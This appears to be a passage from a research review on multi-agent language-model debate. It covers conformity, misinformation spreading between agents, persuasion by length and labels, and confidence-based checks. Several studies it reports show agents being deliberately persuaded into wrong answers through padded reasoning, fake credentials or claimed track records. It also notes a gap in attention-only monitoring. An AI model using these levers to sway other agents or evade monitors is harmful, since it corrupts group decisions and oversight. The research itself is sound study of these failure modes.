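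Debate beat voting by two to five points on questions with images, but the comparison was probably unfair to voting. The vote used step-by-step answers, which lowered some models' scores. On one set of medical images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 45.4% when it answered directly and 26.0% when it wrote out its steps. Voting on five step-by-step answers scored 27.0%, while debate scored 42.6%.

Li and colleagues also tested a design in which one agent has to argue against the other. It averaged 38.2% with Llama 3.1-8B, compared with 51.0% for one agent that answered directly. Forced disagreement lowered scores much less with stronger models, but for all five models it averaged less than ordinary debate across the text benchmarks.

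### Weak partners and lost right answers

Wynn and colleagues mixed models of different strengths. Alone, GPT-4o-mini scored 75% to 93% on their three tests, Llama-3.1-8B 56% to 76%, and Mistral-7B 34% to 42%. The next table compares the vote on the agents' first answers with the vote after two rounds of debate. Each figure comes from five runs of 100 questions.

| Group of three | Common sense | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths |
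|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 1 of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
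| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common sense. Many of the changes are too small to mean much, since the figures have standard errors of up to four points. Two Llamas and one Mistral lost 7 to 8 points on every test, even though the stronger model was in the majority. One Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40% to 28% on MMLU, so discussion overturned at least 30% of the votes that had been right. Three Mistrals ended at 24.4% on the same test, about the score from guessing among four options.

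The groups with a GPT-4o-mini majority changed little. The group with one GPT-4o-mini and two Llamas improved on MMLU and maths, as did the group with one of each model. A strong agent can therefore persuade weaker peers, as Hu and colleagues' theory allows, but the result with two Mistrals shows that it does not do so reliably.

Debate can look useful if it is compared only with a single agent. On the maths problems, one Llama scored 76.4% and three Llamas debating scored 84.2%, but three Llamas voting without discussion scored 87.6%.

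Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual answers. More of them changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and most agents that started out wrong stayed wrong. The paper shows these changes in bar charts without exact counts. The comparison partly reflects how accurate the agents were at the start, because a group that is mostly right has more right answers that can change. If 80% of answers start out right, changing 5% of those to wrong lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points, while correcting 15% of the wrong ones raises it by only 3.

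An agent was most likely to give up a right answer when neither of its peers shared it. This looks like conformity, but a question that only one agent gets right may be hard, and that agent may have been unsure anyway. Telling the agents that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers did not reduce how often they gave up right answers, and in many cases increased it.

Li and colleagues looked for causes by reading 100 randomly selected debates that had ended in a wrong answer. In 65 of them, the agents reinforced one another's wrong assumptions, which the researchers call collective delusion. In 17, a right answer came up but was missed in the final step. In the remaining 18, either an agent with the right answer gave in to a wrong consensus or the discussion broke down, for example through repetition.

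The 65% is a share of failed debates, not of all debates. It also doesn't show that discussion caused those failures, because a vote would have failed too if the agents had all started with the same wrong assumption.

### When some agents have read something false

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) controlled where errors came from by giving some agents a short passage containing a false fact that pointed to a wrong answer. No agent was trying to deceive the others. Groups of three debated factual questions, moral judgments and sentences with ambiguous pronouns. The control was a vote on three separate answers from the same model, with the same number of misinformed agents. Without this matched control, debate can look resistant to misinformation merely because two agents that weren't given the false fact outvote the one that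 was.

When one agent was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than the matched vote, and on moral judgments it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models. When two or three agents were misinformed, debate was up to 24 points better. In these cases, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B did better with debate than with the vote on every task. Llama-3.3-70B did better with debate on moral judgments and, when all three agents were misinformed, on factual questions, but it still did worse with debate on pronouns.

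To see why the direction flips, let *V* be the share of questions on which the vote would be right. Let *r* be the share of wrong votes that discussion corrects, and *s* the share of right votes that it spoils. Then

debate accuracy − vote accuracy = (1 − *V*)*r* − *Vs*

Suppose debate corrects a fraction *r* = 30% of wrong votes and changes a fraction *s* = 10% of right ones to wrong. When only one agent is misinformed, the other two usually outvote it, so the vote might be right 85% of the time. Debate then gains 4.5 percentage points and loses 8.5, a net loss of 4. When two agents are misinformed, the vote might be right only 30% of the time. Debate then gains 21 points and loses 3, a net gain of 18. At these rates, debate helps whenever the vote would be right less than *r*/(*r* + *s*), or 75%, of the time.

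In practice, the two rates also depend on the group, and discussion can correct a wrong vote only if some agent can find the right answer. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, an agent often could. When one agent was misinformed, it gave the intended wrong answer at the start of only 30–64% of debates, so even agents that had read the passage did not always believe it. A group that doesn't know the answer is unlikely to correct itself, which may be why the Mistral groups got worse on MMLU even though most of their first votes were wrong, and why the vote beat debate on GPQA.

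Becker and colleagues found that misinformed agents had more influence because they disagreed with their peers more often, not because they were more persuasive. They disagreed with 50–93% of their peers' answers, compared with 7–39% for uninformed agents. When an uninformed agent disagreed with a peer, it was no more likely to adopt the peer's answer if that peer was misinformed than if it was uninformed. Other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24–62% of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first.

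Debate limited the damage from misinformation but did not undo it. A fully misinformed group still scored 16 to 45 points below one uninformed agent. Adding a one-sentence warning to the prompt that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points when the group voted, and did not measurably lower scores when the information was true. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never improved accuracy.

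### Reading one another's suspicions

Agents can also mislead one another with observations that are true but irrelevant. In *POIROT* (2026), Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues asked the agents in a system to work out which part of it had caused a failure. Each agent wrote a report that assessed its own behaviour, gave evidence about the others and listed any suspects. Each agent then voted privately, after reading either its own report alone or all the reports.

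Reading all the reports made unanimous votes more common in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks. Across these combinations, the agents were unanimous in 0–39% of cases before reading the reports and 30–79% afterwards. Accuracy fell sharply on one task, a simulated trading firm with twelve agents and one planted fault, and did not change significantly on the other two.

| Model | Accuracy, own report only | Accuracy, all reports | Unanimous votes |
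|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85% | 36% | 0% → 55% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 83% | 34% | 0% → 43% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 67% | 54% | 4% → 30% |

For the first two models, sharing the reports turned about half of the 102 cases from right to wrong and corrected none.

Many agents still named the true culprit. Most reports also mentioned a harmless oddity in the trading data: financial results dated later than the day of the simulation. Agents could vote for several suspects, and after reading the reports, many added the analyst who had handled those results. That analyst then received as much support as the culprit, and the group often blamed the analyst instead. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the agents had stopped looking for the cause of the failure and started listing everything unusual.

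Sharing reasoning can also improve individual votes without helping the group. On a set of 121 failure logs, reading the reports raised the share of GPT-OSS 120B agents' votes that were exactly right from 20% to 36%. But the agents also became unanimous in 69% of cases, up from 23%, so the group's accuracy rose by only 1.7 points, well within chance.

Letting the agents question one another before voting made them less unanimous in most settings, but it didn't restore their independence. Questioning recovered part of the loss on the trading task for two of the three models, but it lowered accuracy by 13 to 16 points for all three in a simulated rehabilitation clinic. The full procedure of sharing and questioning never did significantly better than voting after a private report.

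### Model groups agree more often than people

People also influence one another in discussion, but they seem to reach full agreement less often than language models do. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used records of 100 human groups that had discussed the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards and decide which to turn over to test a rule, such as "a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other". The correct choice is to turn over every card showing a vowel or an odd number.

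Shao replaced each person with an agent that started from that person's answer before the discussion. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51% ended in full agreement. The model groups did so 85% of the time with DeepSeek in chat mode and 96% of the time in reasoning mode. Across all 100 human groups, only 24% agreed, but silent participants with out-of-date recorded answers lowered that figure. Shao chose the 45-group comparison after seeing the data. A second comparison, which used the answers people submitted, gave almost the same gaps between human and model groups, at 34 and 44 points.

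Another test hid the agents' messages from one another. In chat mode, this cut full agreement from 87% to 31%:

| Chat-mode groups | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Messages hidden | 26.3% | 4.7% |
| Messages visible | 55.0% | 32.0% |

Exchanging messages doubled the share of groups that agreed on the right answer, but it also multiplied the share that agreed on a wrong answer by about seven. Unanimous answers were right 85% of the time when the agents could not read one another's messages and 63% of the time when they could.

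In reasoning mode, the agents agreed in 91% of groups even with messages hidden, and always on the right answer. Much of their agreement came from solving a familiar puzzle in the same way. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", these agents still agreed in 99% of groups, but in 74% of all groups they agreed on a wrong answer. Shao did not repeat the hidden-message test with this version, so it is unclear how many of these errors came from discussion rather than similar reasoning.

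### Debating only when the first answer looks doubtful

If discussion mostly helps when the first answer is likely to be wrong, a system could use it only in those cases. Yoa and colleagues built LASE to do this. A leader agent answers first, and the system measures how confident the model was in the words of its answer. If confidence is high, the process ends. Otherwise, one agent criticizes the answer and the leader revises it. If the leader is still unsure, a second agent offers support, and the system can then call on an expert agent. The other agents never debate among themselves.

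The table shows results for Gemini 2.0 Flash on 500 maths problems.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 80.0% | 700 |
| Vote on seven answers | 86.4% | 5,200 |
| Full debate | 74.8% | 11,800 |
| LASE | 87.2% | 1,100 |
| Vote on five LASE answers | 88.0% | 5,400 |

LASE solved only four more problems than the vote, which could easily be chance, but it used about a fifth of the tokens. With GPT-4.1-mini, LASE scored 74.2% on the same problems, and both the vote and full debate scored 73.8%. Full debate scored higher than the vote on a set of harder maths problems, where GPT-4.1-mini scored 86.4% with debate, 84.7% with a vote and 86.6% with LASE.

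A model's confidence is a useful but imperfect guide to whether its answer is right. In tests with both models, 85.5% of answers were right when the model gave every token a probability of at least 99%, compared with 50.9% when the least likely token had a probability below 50%. LASE would leave most confident errors alone, including misconceptions that all the agents share. Yoa and colleagues did not test a leader that reconsiders doubtful answers by itself, so some of the improvement over a single answer may come from the extra attempt rather than from the other agents' messages.

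### When to overturn a majority

Choi and colleagues kept the debate but tried two ways of protecting the majority's answer. In one, an agent kept its answer if it matched the majority of the previous round. In the other, each agent had a 30% chance of adopting that majority's answer. Both raised the average for Qwen's two-round debate by about three points, to roughly 76%, still slightly below the 76.9% from a vote without debate.

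They also calculated that the average would rise to about 83% if agents never abandoned a right answer once they had given it. No real system could follow this rule, because it requires knowing the right answer. The rule also preserves lucky guesses, but the result suggests that debates produce many right answers that agents later abandon.

Even after a debate, the majority can also outvote an agent that has the right answer. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) ran debates among GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,754 questions. The final vote split two to one in 686 cases, and the lone agent was right in 175 of them, or 25.5%. Always siding with the minority would therefore do far more harm than good, so a rule for overturning the majority has to identify the cases where the minority is more likely to be right.

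He and colleagues trained a small statistical classifier on 22 features of the debate, such as how often other agents endorsed each side's reasoning and whether the minority introduced new arguments. It overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, which raised accuracy by 1.71 points. When GPT-4o read the debates and decided instead, it corrected more wrong majorities (70) but also overturned 94 correct ones, so accuracy fell by 1.37 points. A judge with the same weaknesses as the debaters may find the same wrong arguments convincing.

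The classifier's advantage may be smaller in practice because He and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each of six benchmarks, using the same questions on which they measured the improvement. With a single cut-off for all six, the largest improvement was 1.08 points. On school maths problems, the classifier made 11 correct reversals, more than a quarter of its total, and no mistakes.

A rule for settling split votes can't help when every agent agrees on a wrong answer. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that in debates among three different models, 23.9% of the questions on which the agents initially disagreed ended with all three agreeing on a wrong answer. Debate followed by a vote was still the most accurate of the standard methods tested, so the paper proposes keeping the debate and adding a check on whether to act on its result.

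Each agent gives a probability for every option, and the system averages these across agents. It then lists every option whose average is above a threshold. It sets the threshold using questions with known answers, so that the list should include the right answer at least 95% of the time. If only one option is on the list, the system acts on it. Otherwise, it passes the question to a person. This can expose doubt behind a unanimous vote. For example, three agents might all prefer option A but give it an average probability of only 55%, with 40% for option B.

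At the end of the debates, this check flagged 81.9% of the 586 cases in which the agents had agreed on a wrong answer. It does not make the agents more accurate, and people have to review some questions that the agents got right. Simpler rules, such as requiring a minimum probability for the top answer, caught about as many errors. Unlike those rules, Wang and colleagues' method guarantees how often, on average, its list includes the right answer, as long as new questions resemble the ones used to set the threshold and the number of rounds is fixed in advance.

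## Experiments on the message: what the reasoning adds to the answer

Some researchers edit agents' messages to test whether the answer or the rationale causes other agents to change their answers. They remove the rationale, remove the answer, or pair the answer with another agent's rationale.

Batra and colleagues published the most detailed of these experiments in October 2026. They used three open-weight models with 8 to 10 billion parameters: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Their 2,400 questions cover knowledge and reasoning, moral and political values, and safety, such as whether to refuse a request. Of these, 1,700 have a reference answer. The other 700 have none, such as whether legislators should face term limits, so a change of answer shows that a peer had influence but can't be scored as right or wrong. The main debates ran for three rounds, with independent reflection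 as the control.

### Four versions of one message

Suppose an agent answered *X* in round 0 and a peer answered *Y*. To measure how far the peer's message moves the agent, Batra and colleagues make it begin its final answer at once and read the probability that the model gives to each option. They call the result the adoption margin:

*m* = log *p*(*Y*) − log *p*(*X*)

The margin is negative when the agent leans towards its own answer and positive when it leans towards the peer's. An increase of 1 multiplies the odds of *Y* against *X* by about 2.7. The table shows how four versions of the message affected Qwen, averaged over all the questions.

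| What the agent reads from its peers | Change in margin | Odds of *Y* multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the reflection message) | 0 | 1 |
| Only the line with the final answer | 0.59 | 1.8 |
| Everything except that line | 1.31 | 3.7 |
| The whole response | 1.95 | 7.0 |

For example, an agent might give its own answer a probability of 70% and the peer's 20%, which is a margin of −1.25. The bare answer would raise the margin to −0.66, so the agent would still find its own answer almost twice as likely. The reasoning would raise it to 0.06, making the peer's answer slightly more likely than the agent's own. With the whole response, the peer's answer would be twice as likely.

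Batra and colleagues divide the reasoning's effect, 1.31, by the sum of the two parts' effects, 1.31 and 0.59, and conclude that the reasoning accounts for 69% of the influence. The share was 60% on Gemma, and on values questions it was between 66% and 70% for all three models. The two effects add up to the effect of the whole response only on Qwen. The whole response moved the margin by 0.69 more than the parts combined on Llama and by 0.43 less on Gemma, so a percentage is only a rough description for those two models.

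Deleting the last line also doesn't hide the answer. If the rationale adds 5, 12 and 13, a reader can still tell that the peer got 30 cm. The figure of 1.31 therefore measures the effect of the reasoning and any answer inferred from it. A cleaner estimate is the difference between the whole response and the bare answer, which is 1.36 on Qwen. This is how much the reasoning adds for an agent that already knows its peer's answer, and it's more than twice the effect of the answer alone. Agents that only counted answers, as in Choi and colleagues' model, would show no such difference.

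### Good arguments and long ones

The reasoning was also much longer than the answer line, and length alone can persuade a language model. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, had one model try to talk another out of a correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Some of the persuading models write a separate block of thinking before they reply, and the experimenters could send this thinking with the message or hold it back. This is one of the few experiments that shared full chains of thought, although only a summary was available for some of the models.

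Sending the thinking raised the share of readers who adopted the wrong answer by 21 percentage points on average. Zhao and colleagues then replaced the thinking with other text. The padding, random words and repeated conclusion in the next table were all as long as the original thinking.

| Text sent with the persuasive message | Readers persuaded |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The sender's own thinking | 65.8% |
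| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
| Random words | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's thinking about the same question | 32.4% |

The real thinking added 19.5 points, and padding added 16. The content of the thinking still mattered when it conflicted with the message. Thinking borrowed from another model made the sender less persuasive than no thinking. In these tests the right answer was always option A and the target was always option D, so the exact rates may partly reflect a preference for certain letters.

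Padding has less effect on other models. Hao and colleagues showed three models a wrong answer from a single peer and varied only the text around it. They picked 500 cases from questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, and told each model that it had previously answered correctly.

| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
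| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| The answer and general text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and a plausible wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The percentages show how often each model adopted the wrong answer. Adding general text made GPT-4o more likely to do so and DeepSeek less likely. A plausible argument about the question itself produced higher rates than general text for all three models, by 9 to 25 percentage points. The argument was also about 100 tokens longer, which may account for some of GPT-4o's increase, but length is an unlikely explanation for DeepSeek, whose rate fell when general text was added.

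A short reason adds little when several peers already agree. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) told 23 open-weight models that four peers all disagreed with them. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the models switched from a correct answer to the peers' wrong one 22.8% of the time when the peers only stated their answer and 24.9% of the time when they added a one-line reason. On very hard science questions, the reason made almost no difference (54.8% and 54.9%). Peers who said they were certain persuaded the models less often than peers who only stated the answer. The models had to answer immediately, and the one-line reasons were much shorter than the full responses in a debate.

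More persuasive messages don't necessarily lead to better group decisions. In their main experiment, Hao and colleagues gave five GPT-4o agents a second chance to answer 1,040 questions on which they had disagreed. The average agent was right 42.2% of the time after reflecting alone, 44.5% after seeing its peers' answers, and 45.9% after seeing their reasoning as well. But across the full set of 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time both after reflection alone and after the agents had read all the reasoning. Compared with reflection alone, sharing the reasoning corrected 107 majority votes, made another 107 wrong, and used 57% more tokens.

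Hao and colleagues also identified 487 cases in which an agent kept its answer when it reflected and when it saw only its peers' answers, but switched to a peer's answer when it read the reasoning. The agent went from wrong to right in 146 of these cases, from right to wrong in 166, and from one wrong answer to another in 175. These switches therefore did not improve accuracy overall.

### Answers settled before the writing starts

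Batra and colleagues tested whether a debating agent weighs its peers' arguments as it writes its own reasoning. They collected every response in which an agent changed its answer, on questions with a fixed set of options. They then cut off the agent's reasoning at different points, including before the first word, and made it answer there. The table shows how often the agent already gave its new answer when it was cut off before the first word.

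| Model | Changes after reading peers | Changes during reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

About half to two thirds of the changes of answer in debate were therefore predictable from what the agent had read. When agents kept their previous answer, the early answer matched the final one 97–99% of the time in both conditions.

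An agent that reflects alone receives nothing new to read, so any reason to change its answer usually has to emerge while it writes, which makes the change harder to predict. The comparison between debate and reflection shows that peers' text is often enough to change an answer, but not that debating agents pay less attention to their own reasoning. Between a third and a half of the changes in debate could not be predicted when the agent started writing, so the writing probably contributed to many of them.

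Two further tests on Qwen replaced the agent's reasoning with other text before it answered. With neutral filler sentences, the gap between debate and reflection stayed at about 47 points. With reasoning Qwen had written for a different question, the gap fell to 4.6 points. Batra and colleagues conclude that unrelated reasoning largely removes the effect. However, most of the narrowing came from the reflection control, whose figure rose from 22.3% to 48.0%, while the debate figure fell only from 65.4% to 52.6%.

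These results matter for the next round, because a rationale that defends an already copied answer could look to peers like another independent argument.

Batra and colleagues also traced how the peers' text affects the answer inside the model. Attention lets a model draw on earlier text as it processes later words. When they blocked all attention to the peers' messages, the peers' influence disappeared in Llama and Gemma, but about a fifth of it remained in Qwen. Most of Qwen's layers carry information forward in a different way, so a monitoring tool that tracked only attention would miss some of the peers' influence.

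### Whom the message seems to come from

Agents give a response more weight when it is labelled as their own. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on an agent's previous response and a peer's response, leaving the text unchanged. The margin shifted towards whichever response was labelled as the agent's own, by 0.75 on Qwen, 1.09 on Llama and 1.30 on Gemma. On Qwen, this shift is larger than the effect of a peer's bare answer. Moving the response to a different place in the prompt changed the margin by 0.03 or less.

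They also introduced a peer as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The next table shows how these one-sentence descriptions changed the adoption margin.

| Change in the description | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person to professor | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.79 |
| Poor record to strong record | +0.56 | +0.88 | +1.91 |
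| No description to professor with a poor record | −0.20 | −0.99 | −0.97 |

All three models responded more to the record than to the title. This is sensible if the record is accurate, but the agents' only evidence for it was the sentence in the prompt. A system that keeps real scores for its agents could use this effect to direct trust, but agents allowed to describe themselves could abuse it.

Job titles had a modest effect in another experiment. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four small models the answers of six peers, without reasons. When the peers were split, giving one of them a title such as "team leader" raised the share of right answers that the models abandoned from 15.6% to 20.6%. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers even without a title.

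Meaningless group labels can also affect how often a model adopts its peers' answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered a question correctly on its own and then saw seven peers give the same wrong letter, again without reasons. Models switched to that letter 13.3% of the time. When the prompt assigned the model to Group Blue, the model switched 16.4% of the time if the peers were also in Group Blue and 4.2% of the time if they were in Group Green.

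Claimed credentials had an effect of similar size. Calling the peers safety-aligned or safety-audited raised the rate from 13.3% to 19.6%, and saying they lacked this status lowered it to 6.2%. The peers gave the same wrong letters in every case.

### From individual changes to group agreement

Batra and colleagues then measured how this influence affects a group of three. The accuracy figures in the next table are in percentage points and cover questions with a reference answer.

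| Result | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy compared with the first vote | +1.2 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Wrong unanimity compared with reflection | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |
| Two-to-one splits that became unanimous for the initial majority | 76% | 73% | 83% |
| Unanimous after 12 rounds of debate | 98.9% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Unanimous after 12 rounds of reflection | 36.8% | 35.9% | 35.4% |

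With Qwen and Gemma, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than the vote, while Llama's smaller gain could be due to chance. Llama's average combines a rise from 73.9% to 78.1% on safety questions with a fall from 75.7% to 71.6% on knowledge questions. These small gains are in line with other comparisons between debate and voting.

Even the one-point gain may overstate the value of discussion. Batra and colleagues describe the vote as using the same computation as the debate, but it uses three responses per question and the debate uses twelve. Debate's accuracy gains over reflection were inconclusive on Qwen and Gemma. Llama did better in debate, but mainly because reflection made it less accurate. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) likewise found that small models correcting their own answers without discussion matched or beat debate on hard MMLU questions.

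The increase in shared errors after debate is clearer. With Qwen, all three agents agreed on a wrong answer on 9.8% of questions after debate and 6.6% after reflecting alone. With Llama, the rates were 19.2% and 11.8%. When the first majority was wrong, all three agents ended up agreeing on that wrong answer 76% of the time after debate on both models, compared with 54% on Qwen and 43% on Llama after reflecting alone.

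In a longer run of twelve rounds on 600 questions, debate left the agents with little independence. On questions where they had initially disagreed, the three debaters ended up worth 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reflected alone. By the usual formula, that means an error correlation of 0.90 to 0.97 in debate and 0.21 to 0.38 in reflection. After the first round of discussion, 70–90% of debating groups made no further changes. After twelve rounds, debaters agreed on a wrong answer in 40–57% of the initially disputed cases, compared with 9–21% for reflection, but each figure is based on only about 45 groups.

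The initial majority won 73–83% of the time, only somewhat more often than it would if agents ignored all reasoning and copied answers at random. If each agent copied the answer of a randomly chosen group member in each round, possibly its own, the expected share of agents with each answer would stay constant, so a two-to-one majority would eventually win two thirds of the time. With Qwen and Gemma, the initial majority won about as often in groups that ended up wrong as in groups that ended up right. If agents with good arguments regularly persuaded wrong majorities, the majority should have won less often in the groups that ended up right.

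### Rationales paired with other agents' answers

Shuffling rationales among agents tests whether it matters that a rationale belongs to the answer it appears with. Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, did this with groups of six Qwen2.5-7B agents. The agents talked in pairs for 20 rounds, and each could see a short history of its recent exchanges. In one condition, agents chose an answer and then wrote a rationale for it. In a second, they wrote the rationale first. In a third, they also wrote the rationale first, but the system shuffled the rationales so that they no longer belonged to the answers they appeared with.

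The table shows results for 100 MMLU questions on which the model had been especially uncertain.

| Condition | Answers right | All six right | All six give one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first, then rationale | 36.6% | 20.8% | 28.3% |
| Rationale first | 43.0% | 30.0% | 30.8% |
| Rationale first, then shuffled | 42.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |

Matched rationales increased agreement on right answers by 4.2 points and on wrong answers by 3.8, compared with shuffled rationales. Individual accuracy barely changed. Agents apparently responded to whether a rationale fitted its answer, but a fitting rationale helped wrong answers spread almost as much as right ones.

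Most of the gain in accuracy came from writing a rationale before answering, which raised accuracy by about 6 points. Nearly all of this gain remained when the agents read shuffled rationales, so they seem to have benefited much more from the reasoning they wrote than from the reasoning they read.

On 295 easier science questions, the three conditions differed by only one point in accuracy, and the shuffled rationales did slightly better than the matched ones (88.7% and 88.0%). They also produced less wrong agreement (5.3% and 6.8%). These results all come from one small model and one random seed. Each question appears four times in the averages, once for each way of pairing the agents, so the MMLU percentages are based on 100 questions, not 400 independent ones. Differences of about 4 points could easily change in a second run.

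### Writing reasons and reading them

Soffer and colleagues found direct evidence that an agent's own reasoning can protect it from its peers' errors. When they told 12 models to explain their reasoning before answering, the models adopted the peers' wrong answer 6.7% of the time instead of 13.3%. Most effects of group labels also became too small to distinguish from chance.

An agent's own reasoning can help it resist a wrong answer from its peers, even though reasoning in a peer's message makes that message more persuasive. An agent that has to answer at once can use only its first impression and what its peers wrote. If it works through the problem first, it has its own result to compare with both. Suppose seven peers say that a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm has a perimeter of 32 cm. An agent that adds the sides gets 30 cm, which gives it a reason to reject their answer regardless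 of how many peers agree. Reading a peer's rationale doesn't provide this independent check, because the peer chose which steps to include, and an error in them may look like a finished calculation.

If the explanation is right, writing out its reasoning should help an agent only when it can work out the answer, and Hussain and Nielbo found roughly that. They measured resistance, the share of right answers that a model keeps when its peers are wrong, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers that it corrects when its peers are right. Five prompts designed to reduce conformity without asking for reasoning each improved one measure and worsened the other. The strongest published method raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points but lowered receptivity by 15.3 points, so it mostly made models keep their answers whether or not they were right.

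Unlike the other methods, reasoning first raised both resistance (by 7.2 points) and receptivity (by 9.6) on MMLU subjects where models could derive the answer. But it had the same trade-off as the other methods on very hard science questions and on factual questions such as dates and names. If a model doesn't remember the year of an event, writing more steps won't give it anything to check.

Small models may not reason well enough to benefit reliably. Qu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning helped four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters keep their right answers when all six peers were wrong, but not when the peers were split.

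The order of reading and writing probably matters as well. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, the agents read only letters, so the first argument in the conversation was their own. The debaters in Batra and colleagues' experiment read two full responses before writing anything, and by then many of their new answers were settled. Zhao and colleagues come closest to testing both effects together. When readers used their own thinking mode, they were 3.4 points less likely to accept a wrong answer from a message without the sender's thinking, and 10.4 points less likely when the message included it. Both reductions were smaller than the 21 points that the sender gained by sharing its thinking.

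Soffer and colleagues therefore recommend that agents commit to an answer before they see anyone else's. Agents in ordinary debate already do this in round 0, but the protection may not last into later rounds. A system can preserve it by recording the first answers and requiring evidence, such as a calculation another agent has checked, before an agent can change its answer.

### Small models and frontier models

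Experiments on models with 8 to 10 billion parameters can show that these effects exist, but not how strong they are in today's most capable models. Stronger models seem to conform less on questions they can solve. Without step-by-step reasoning, the smallest models Soffer and colleagues tested, with up to 4 billion parameters, adopted the wrong letter 27.8% of the time, compared with 7.1% for models with 27 billion or more. Reasoning reduced these rates to 14.3% and 2.6%.

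A model's accuracy may do more than its size to protect it from bad arguments. Across the 23 models Hussain and Nielbo tested, the number of active parameters had almost no relation to conformity on MMLU, while more accurate models conformed less. The relation between accuracy and conformity was even stronger across subjects, with models conforming most often in the subjects they knew least about. A frontier model may therefore ignore bad arguments on the questions in these experiments but follow them on problems at the limit of its ability, where people are most likely to want a second opinion.

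Among larger hosted models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted a wrong answer 37% of the time when it came with a plausible argument, compared with 87% for GPT-4o, although the cases had been chosen for GPT-4o's weaknesses. Both models adopted the wrong answer more often with the argument than without it. Stronger models may therefore also be persuaded more by an argument than by a bare answer, even if the size of the effect differs.

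Outsiders also cannot repeat some of the measurements on commercial models, because blocking attention requires the model's weights and cutting off its reasoning partway requires the raw chain of thought. Frontier models often reason at length in private before they write to anyone. It is unknown whether their answers, too, are often settled as soon as they have read their peers' messages, or whether the longer reasoning gives them a real chance to disagree.

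## Experiments with divided information: when agents must talk

In most of the debate experiments, every agent had the whole question, so the group could vote without discussing it. When each agent has only some of the facts, the agents have to talk, and their performance is compared with that of a single agent that has all the facts.

### The evacuation problem

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a benchmark of 65 such tasks called HiddenBench. In one of them, four village leaders must decide where to evacuate. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels stocked with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has a usable school without much privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails there, though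 it also has a driveway. Each leader has one further fact:

1. The river is just below the level of the bridge.
2. A dam upstream is about to release water.
3. A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
4. A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge and the last two rule out the tunnel, so the right choice is North Hill. No single fact is enough to rule out the bridge or the tunnel. The fact that the river is still below the bridge may even sound reassuring, so the agent that knows it has little reason to mention it. The agents also aren't told in the prompt that they have different facts. This is a hard case of the selection problem that Chu and Shen describe.

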